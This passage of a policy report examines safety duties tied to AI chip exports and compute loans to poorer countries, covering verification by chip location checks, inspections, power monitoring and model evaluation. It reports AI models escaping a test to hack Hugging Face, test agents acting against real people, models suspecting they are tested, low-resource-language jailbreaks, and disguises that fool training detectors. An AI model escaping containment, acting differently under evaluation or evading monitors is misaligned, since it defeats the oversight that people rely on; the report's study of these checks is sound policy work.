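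Free models also make local training less of a concern. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s could train the equivalent of a leading 2026 model in 80 days, but only after two more years of progress in methods. By then, a model that good would probably have been free to download for more than a year. Testing the locally trained model would therefore prevent little harm, since people could do the same harm with the downloaded one. Testing would matter more if developers stopped releasing their best models, as they might if China limits what its companies can publish. It would also matter more for a cluster of 10,000 chips or more, because its users could train something better than the free models.

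For most recipients, altering a downloaded model is more realistic than training one. CSIS's *An Open Door*, from a Washington think tank, recommends building national or regional facilities that adapt open models to local needs, because adapting a large model costs much less than creating one. A rough rule is that training takes six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose a developer adapts a model that uses 50 billion of its parameters at a time, with a billion tokens of local text:

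> 6 × 50 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations
>
> Time on 100 H100s: about two hours

A developer who wanted to remove a model's safeguards might need even less compute. Any compute threshold low enough to cover that work would also cover students who adapt a model to write better Hausa. A contract could instead require anyone who publishes an altered version of a very capable model to repeat the original developer's safety tests and publish both sets of results. That would reveal accidental damage to the safeguards, but someone who removed them on purpose would be unlikely to report it.

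### Misuse that would move elsewhere

A condition on hosting would require the data centre to check its customers and stop those who use AI for crime, but criminals can rent machines in another country. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users as an update. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that budget does not need a national data centre. The World Bank quotes $98 an hour for a cloud machine with H100s. At that price, even the three machines needed for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $7,000 a day, and smaller models need much less hardware.

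Moonshot could not stop such a customer either, because people can run its models without an account. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for an earlier model, Kimi K3, overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within three days of the model's announcement, but the company still planned to publish the weights for others to host.

Hosting conditions work better on customers who have a reason to stay. A start-up with subsidised computing time would lose the subsidy if it left, and a hospital may have to keep its patients' records in the country. A group that needs thousands of chips for months has few other providers to choose from, and the American chip rule already requires checks on some large users. But a gang cloning voices for phone scams can quickly move elsewhere or run a small model on a home computer.

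Customer checks could still be worth having. If most cloud companies verify their customers and one subsidised data centre does not, criminals will look for that data centre. Attackers from other countries would then fill the recipient's cheap facility, and foreign networks could block its honest customers. Records of who rented which machines would also help the police after an attack. Because customer checks protect the data centre's own business, they are one of the easier duties for a recipient to accept.

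### Harm inside the recipient country

Tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks would miss most failures in public services. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials used software that combined government records to decide which families were too well off for subsidised food. Some poor families lost their ration cards because of its mistakes. Testing whether the software could help build a weapon would not reveal those mistakes. Such a system can also run on ordinary servers without any AI chips.

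Testing in the wrong language causes a similar problem. Suppose a health ministry's chatbot answers 95 percent of questions correctly in English but 80 percent in Hausa. These figures are invented:

> 10,000 questions a week in English: 500 wrong answers
>
> 10,000 questions a week in Hausa: 2,000 wrong answers

If the ministry tested only in English, it would expect a quarter of the errors its Hausa-speaking patients actually receive.

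Language can also matter for severe risks. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into Zulu and got harmful answers to about half of them, compared with fewer than 1 percent in English. Newer models are probably harder to jailbreak this way, but Brookings notes that developers still did most of their testing in English in 2025. African evaluators could therefore find dangers that a foreign lender's tests would miss. The essay suggests that they offer this skill to AI companies in return for access to the companies' models. One African safety researcher described such access as hard to get.

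The harm from surveillance can grow as the system improves. A facial recognition system that correctly identified every protester would pass an accuracy test. Citizens also need limits on when the police may use it, a record of each search and a court that hears complaints. A supplier could refuse to let such a system run on its machines, or it could demand those records. But the government that would have to accept either condition is often the one running the surveillance, and it could run the surveillance on its own servers instead.

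### Matching each risk to a duty

The table suggests a duty for each risk and the party best placed to carry it out.

| Risk | Most useful duty | Who should bear it | What a condition on the recipient's compute could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful new model trained locally | Tests for dangerous abilities before anyone uses the model | The developer, with the data centre reporting large runs | A lot at big sites, almost nothing at small ones |
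| A free model that is dangerous from the start | Tests before the weights are public | The original developer, often in China or the United States | Almost nothing |
| A free model with its safeguards removed | Repeated safety tests before publication | Whoever alters the model | Something against accidents, little against deliberate misuse |
| Criminals renting machines | Customer checks and records | The data centre or cloud company | Something, especially if other companies do the same |
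| Faulty public services | Trials in local languages, appeals and incident reports | The ministry that buys the system, with its contractor | A useful amount if the supplier also pays for the trials |
| Surveillance | Legal limits, search records and complaints | Parliament, the courts and the police | Little if the government objects |

The invented loan clause from the start of the report would have to change to fit the first of these duties. It requires tests before a developer *publicly releases* a model, but a model can do damage earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. California already had an AI safety law, but it did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI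 hacks*). A better clause would require basic tests before the developer connects a model to the internet or lets its own staff use it, and would require the data centre to report serious incidents within a few days.

Incident reports are also useful for services that no evaluator thought to test. If clinics had to report every time a chatbot's advice harmed a patient, the ministry might notice after a few weeks that most of the cases involved advice in Hausa. The contract should punish the recipient for hiding an incident but not for reporting one. Otherwise clinics would have the same reason to misreport as the governments that Gavi paid for each vaccinated child.

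Several of the most important safety duties belong in laws on AI developers rather than in the compute deal. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers' transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants American legislation to add risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He runs Anthropic, which would have to obey such a law. If American developers tested their models properly, a Kenyan hospital that rented one would benefit without signing any safety clause. It would gain much less from American law if it downloaded a Chinese model.

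### Is it worth it for so little compute?

Africa and Latin America have about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, so a critic can say that safety conditions there would leave 97 percent of the problem alone. Recipients would meanwhile pay for inspectors, wait longer for approval and perhaps lose their loan to another country. Small recipients would find this especially hard, because a testing office costs much the same whether it watches 1,000 chips or 10,000. Suppose the office costs $1 million a year, and each chip costs $35,000 and lasts five years:

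> 1,000 chips: $7 million a year, so testing adds 14 percent
>
> 10,000 chips: $70 million a year, so testing adds 1.4 percent

A poor country might otherwise spend the extra 14 percent on a cancer-screening project or several university courses. An office shared by ten countries would cost each one less, but its staff would still have few powerful models to test.

However, a recipient with a small share of the world's compute can account for a larger share of the risk. One badly tested model can do harm far from where it was trained, and a cluster of 10,000 chips is large enough to train one, though it is a small part of the world's supply. A data centre that ignores its customers' crimes can also attract more misuse than its size suggests. Both arguments support placing duties on particular sites and customers rather than on every recipient.

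A narrow testing duty would rarely apply to a small recipient, so it would impose little burden but prevent almost no harm there. A supplier could therefore ask a country with 1,000 chips only to check its customers, report incidents and try out public services in local languages. The supplier could help pay for those trials. It could require the demanding tests only at sites with 10,000 chips or more, and review that threshold whenever the recipient replaces its hardware.

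## Can compliance be checked and enforced after delivery?

Someone other than the recipient has to check compliance, because a recipient that gains from good figures may inflate them, as some governments did when Gavi paid them for vaccinations. An outside checker can determine fairly reliably where a chip is. The checker can also establish who rents it and how much computing they do, if the operator keeps honest records. Methods for recognising what kind of work the chip is doing are still being researched, and judging whether a developer tested a model properly is even harder.

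### Where the chips are

A delay-based location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a message. The chip signs its answer with a secret key built into it, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond:

> Reply after 4 milliseconds (2 each way): the chip is within 400 km
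>
> Reply after 100 milliseconds (50 each way): the chip is within 10,000 km

If a server in Nairobi received the faster reply, the chip could not be in China. The slower reply would not rule out China, because Beijing is only about 9,200 km away. A bad connection can also slow the reply, so a country with poor networks would need a server close to the data centre.

The method is cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers worldwide at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure would buy only about 360 Blackwell chips. The check also reveals little private information, since the server measures only a rough distance to the chip and receives no data about what the chip is computing. GPS would be more precise, but its signals do not get through a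 data centre's walls.

Researchers have demonstrated the check on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten ways of checking export conditions and think suppliers could introduce this one in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. Someone could cheat the check by using a fast private line to make a distant chip look closer than it is, or by taking over one of the servers. The check also works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it would miss a theft on the way to the data centre.

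Nvidia already offers software that does part of this job. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025 and now free to chip owners, collects data on power use, temperature and faults. It also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its settings, but Nvidia supports this check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100. Owners can view their chips by site. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia is also developing a timing check that uses its own servers, but Nvidia did not mention one in its launch announcement.

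The software is optional, so a smuggler can leave it off, and TechSpot doubts that it will do much against smuggling. But a loan contract could make it compulsory at one site without a new law.

Congress may soon require something similar for all exports of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for detecting whether exported chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the department up to a year, instead of the original bill's 180 days, and lets it choose inspections over electronic checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version requires only "periodic" inspections, which could give an owner time to move chips back before inspectors arrive.

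The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among the three candidates in November. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century but has not yet passed this one.

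### Inspecting the site

An inspector does not have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 chips and the owner has secretly sold 50 of them. If the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips:

> Chance that none of the 60 is missing: 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 5%
>
> Chance of finding at least one gap: about 95%

The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a real chip. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working copies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector therefore has to switch the machines on. Chips can also be moved after an inspection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian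 data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but the most intrusive of their ten checks. It also takes a lot of staff time. A live video tour costs less, but a dishonest owner could fake the video with AI. They also suggest naming a few chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more would not disrupt much. Many governments would probably rather send the chips to a neutral laboratory.

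Avellar and Grunewald base their ratings on their own judgement rather than trials. They also doubt that BIS, the American export-control agency, has enough staff and money for many inspections. They would let BIS accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet. In the meantime, a development bank could hire its own inspectors, as it already does for environmental risks.

### Who rents the chips and how much they compute

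A data centre operator can ask each customer for its registration, its owners and the purpose of the work, then compare the names with sanctions lists. Exporters already make basic checks of this kind. Commercial services can search company records for hidden links, but errors and gaps in those records limit what they can find. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

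Customer records can reveal business secrets. In a country where the police watch activists, a list of who rents computing time and why could also expose a group that is studying police surveillance. The contract could let the assessor see the list at the data centre without giving a copy to the supplier or the government.

Usage logs show how many chips each customer used and for how long. From these an auditor can estimate the total number of operations. For a customer that rents 500 H100s for 30 days and uses 40 percent of their top speed:

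> 500 × 989 trillion operations a second × 40% × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

The customer could then save its half-trained model, move to another cloud company and continue training with the same amount of computation. The total would be just over 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold above which Trager and colleagues would require a licence, but each company would have seen only half. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to catch fraud.

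The 40 percent figure may also be wrong. If the operator did not measure it, the true figure might be 20 or 60 percent, and the result would range from 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. An operator that wanted to hide a training run could alter the logs. Electricity bills offer a rough cross-check, because heavy computing uses a lot of power.

These audits would be new to export control. They are moderately intrusive because, although the logs do not contain the customer's data, a competitor who saw them could learn when a start-up was running a large training job. Even without audits, data centres have a reason to keep better records, because under November's chip rule they need to know when a customer approaches its limit.

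### What kind of work it was

A customer that uses 500 chips for a month could be training a new model or answering millions of farmers' questions. The logs would look much the same, but the pattern of electricity use might differ. During training, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

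Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an outside meter could detect the rhythm of AI training. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The method needs only two readings a second. Of the eight disguises they then tried, the most effective varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute stretches, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 percent of these runs.

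In small experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise also took 93 to 267 percent more compute. If the same were true of larger models, a run that takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s would take 56 to 106 days.

All the power readings came from a simulation, and those from real data centres may be messier. The method looks for one job that dominates the site and treats smaller training and adaptation jobs as ordinary background. It would probably miss someone who used 100 chips for two hours to remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

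A sensor on each chip's power cable can detect smaller jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it ran a trained model. Software then flagged anything that differed from those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

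An operator could defeat this by slipping training into the recording of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recording stopped the software from detecting one of the disguises, and no alarm warned the checker. An inspector would therefore have to control the machine during the recording. Kimpson also tested only one chip and a very small model. Fitting a probe to each of 10,000 chips would be a large job.

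Both methods intrude little on privacy, since the current shows the pattern of the work but not its content. Neither is ready for a loan contract in 2026. A lender could still have a meter installed while the data centre is under construction, when installation costs least, and agree to use the readings only after independent trials.

### Whether anyone tested the model properly

Evaluation is the hardest duty to check because the assessor has to judge what a model might do, and not only what happened. Suppose an assessor puts 300 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses them all. Even if those requests were a fair sample, the model might still comply with 1 in 100:

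> Chance that such a model refuses all 300: 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%

If users made 100,000 such requests a year, the model would comply with 1,000 of them. The real danger could be greater, because an attacker keeps rewording a request until the model complies.

The developer might also give the assessor a cautious version of the model and release a different one. The assessor can detect this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters even a single number. If the released files have the same fingerprint, they are the files the assessor tested. But developers adjust their models constantly, and each adjustment produces a new fingerprint, so the contract has to specify which changes require a new test.

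Leading models can also suspect that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases. Those tests measured the model's behavior, not its capabilities, and a model that suspects a test may not act any differently. But if it does, a good result shows little about how it will treat real users. A model that a small lab trained from scratch would probably be too weak to suspect a test and change its behavior, but an altered copy of a leading open-weight model might be able to.

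Assessors can look for such suspicions by reading a model's written reasoning, but this may become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

The tests can themselves do harm. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyberattack tests used their internet access to act against real people. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This happened at one of the best-funded public evaluators in the world, so a new national office should not have to run such tests alone, particularly in the many African countries with little evaluation capacity.

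A contract should therefore not oblige a developer to release only "safe" models. It could oblige the developer to run named tests on model files with a recorded fingerprint, keep the complete results and let the assessor repeat a secret selection of the tests. Skipping a test or falsifying a result would be a breach. A worrying score would not be a breach, but it would delay the release while the developer added safeguards and the assessor tested again. A technical committee chosen by both sides could update the tests each year.

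This still requires access to the model, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. The assessor could work on the developer's own machines and take away only the results. A developer that planned to publish the model anyway would have less to protect.

### What a supplier can stop

After a breach, the supplier's options depend on who holds the machines.

| Form of supply | What the supplier can stop | How soon the recipient feels it | Who else it could hurt |
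|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Later shipments, repairs and software support | Months or years | Every user of the site, gradually |
| Data centre built with a loan | Payments still to come | Weeks or months | Builders and taxpayers |
| Cloud access | One customer's account or the whole service | Minutes or days | Nobody else, or everyone |
| Free allocation | The next award of computing time | At renewal, or at once if the contract allows | The researcher's partners |

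Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches, and its monitoring software can read a chip's data but cannot change its settings. A buyer that breaks its promises can therefore keep using the chips it has. Location checks do not prevent this. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that they only produce a report and leave enforcement to an exporter, regulator or inspector. The paper proposes a design that would build enforcement into the hardware.

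CNAS also describes offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops when it has used up its licence, until the supplier issues a new one. This would make a sale more like a rental. CNAS warns that engineers would first have to protect the mechanism against skilled attackers with physical access to the chip. Many governments would also refuse to buy hardware that a foreign company could let expire. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that an early draft of the US Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

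A cloud supplier has far more power. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49 percent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other office services, and the refiner's staff had to find other ways to communicate.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to stop them. Microsoft restored access about a week after the suspension began. But people were already citing the case as a reason to use Indian software, because an American company had enforced a European decision against an Indian business without asking an Indian court.

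The case involved ordinary office software and a dispute about sanctions, so it doesn't show whether a supplier would enforce an AI testing duty. It does show that a supplier can disrupt a large company in days, and that the customer will resent even a short interruption. A safety clause would be easier to defend if the recipient had agreed to the penalty in advance and could appeal before the supplier applied it.

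### Duties on the exporting company

A supplier could avoid some of this resentment by accepting duties itself. On 29 September 2026, several American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are set.

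If the audits turn out to be thorough, a recipient could use them in its own contracts. A health ministry that rents an American model could demand the latest audit report, prompt notice of serious incidents and the right to leave without a penalty if the company drops out of the accord. An auditor would examine the model once, near the people who built it, so 50 small countries would not each have to try. The contract would also bind the company, whose promises to the White House have been only voluntary.

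Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud services, are not among the six. Nvidia is, but an audit of its internal controls could at most cover how it designs its chips and chooses its customers, not what those customers run on the chips. American export law has a similar limit. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a seller must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about a buyer, but is usually not liable for what happens after a resale it had no reason to suspect.

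The accord would not cover most of what people do with open-weight models. A university in Jakarta could buy Nvidia chips, download a model from Moonshot in China, remove its safeguards and publish the result. None of the six companies would have trained, altered or hosted the model, and Moonshot has not signed the accord. Only the university, the data centre or Indonesian law could prevent this.

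### A staged deal

The following invented deal combines these checks. A development bank finances 10,000 chips at $35,000 each for a national computing company. The supplier delivers 1,000 chips first and 9,000 a year later:

> First delivery: $35 million
>
> Second delivery, if the test goes well: $315 million

From the first day, the chips respond to location checks, and the data centre's operator keeps customer records and usage logs. The operator also reports serious incidents. The bank pays for an independent assessor approved by both governments, and for local evaluators to train with the assessor.

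The independent test takes place between months 7 and 10 and has three parts. Inspectors switch on 60 chips chosen at random. The assessor rents computing time under another name and starts a training run large enough to need reporting, to see whether the data centre reports it. The assessor also gives the local evaluators a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, on machines with no internet connection, to see whether they find the problem. The contract sets the pass mark for each part. If the data centre fails, it has three months to correct the fault and try again.

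Either side can appeal to a panel of three people. Each side chooses one member, and those two choose the chair. The panel has 30 days to decide, during which the existing chips keep running and the supplier holds back the second delivery. If the recipient wins, the supplier must deliver within 60 days and pay for the delay. The contract guarantees an amount of computing power, not a particular chip, so that the recipient does not end up with outdated hardware.

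The recipient owns the chips, so the supplier cannot stop a job running on them. The contract therefore requires the data centre to carry out any suspension, which may cover only the part of the work connected with the breach.

| Breach | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model without the required tests | That developer's training jobs | All other customers' work |
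| The data centre falsifies its usage logs | All new training runs large enough to need reporting | Smaller jobs and public services |
| Chips are missing | Further deliveries | Work on the chips that inspectors have found |
| The data centre ignores a suspension, or the government blocks the assessor | Further deliveries and cloud time | Everything on the existing chips |

The supplier's leverage drops sharply after the second delivery. To keep some of it, the deal adds cloud time worth $10 million a year for as long as the recipient complies. With the chances of detection and punishment from the earlier model, 0.6 and 0.5, the recipient would expect to lose this much by cheating:

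> Before the second delivery: 0.6 × 0.5 × $315 million ≈ $95 million
>
> In each later year: 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 million = $3 million

That is more than the $1 million a year that the testing office costs, so saving money would not be a good reason to close it. But it might not persuade a government to delay a model that a powerful local company was about to launch. A recipient could also comply for a year to obtain the 9,000 chips and then ignore its duties. The supplier would have to offer more cloud time or deliver the chips in more stages to deter either kind of breach.

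Delivering the chips in stages costs an honest recipient money too. A building built for 10,000 chips would be nine-tenths empty for a year. If it cost $100 million and the bank charged 6 percent interest, the wait would add about $6 million in interest. The recipient could reduce this by constructing the building in two parts, and the bank could waive interest on the unused part until the second delivery arrives.
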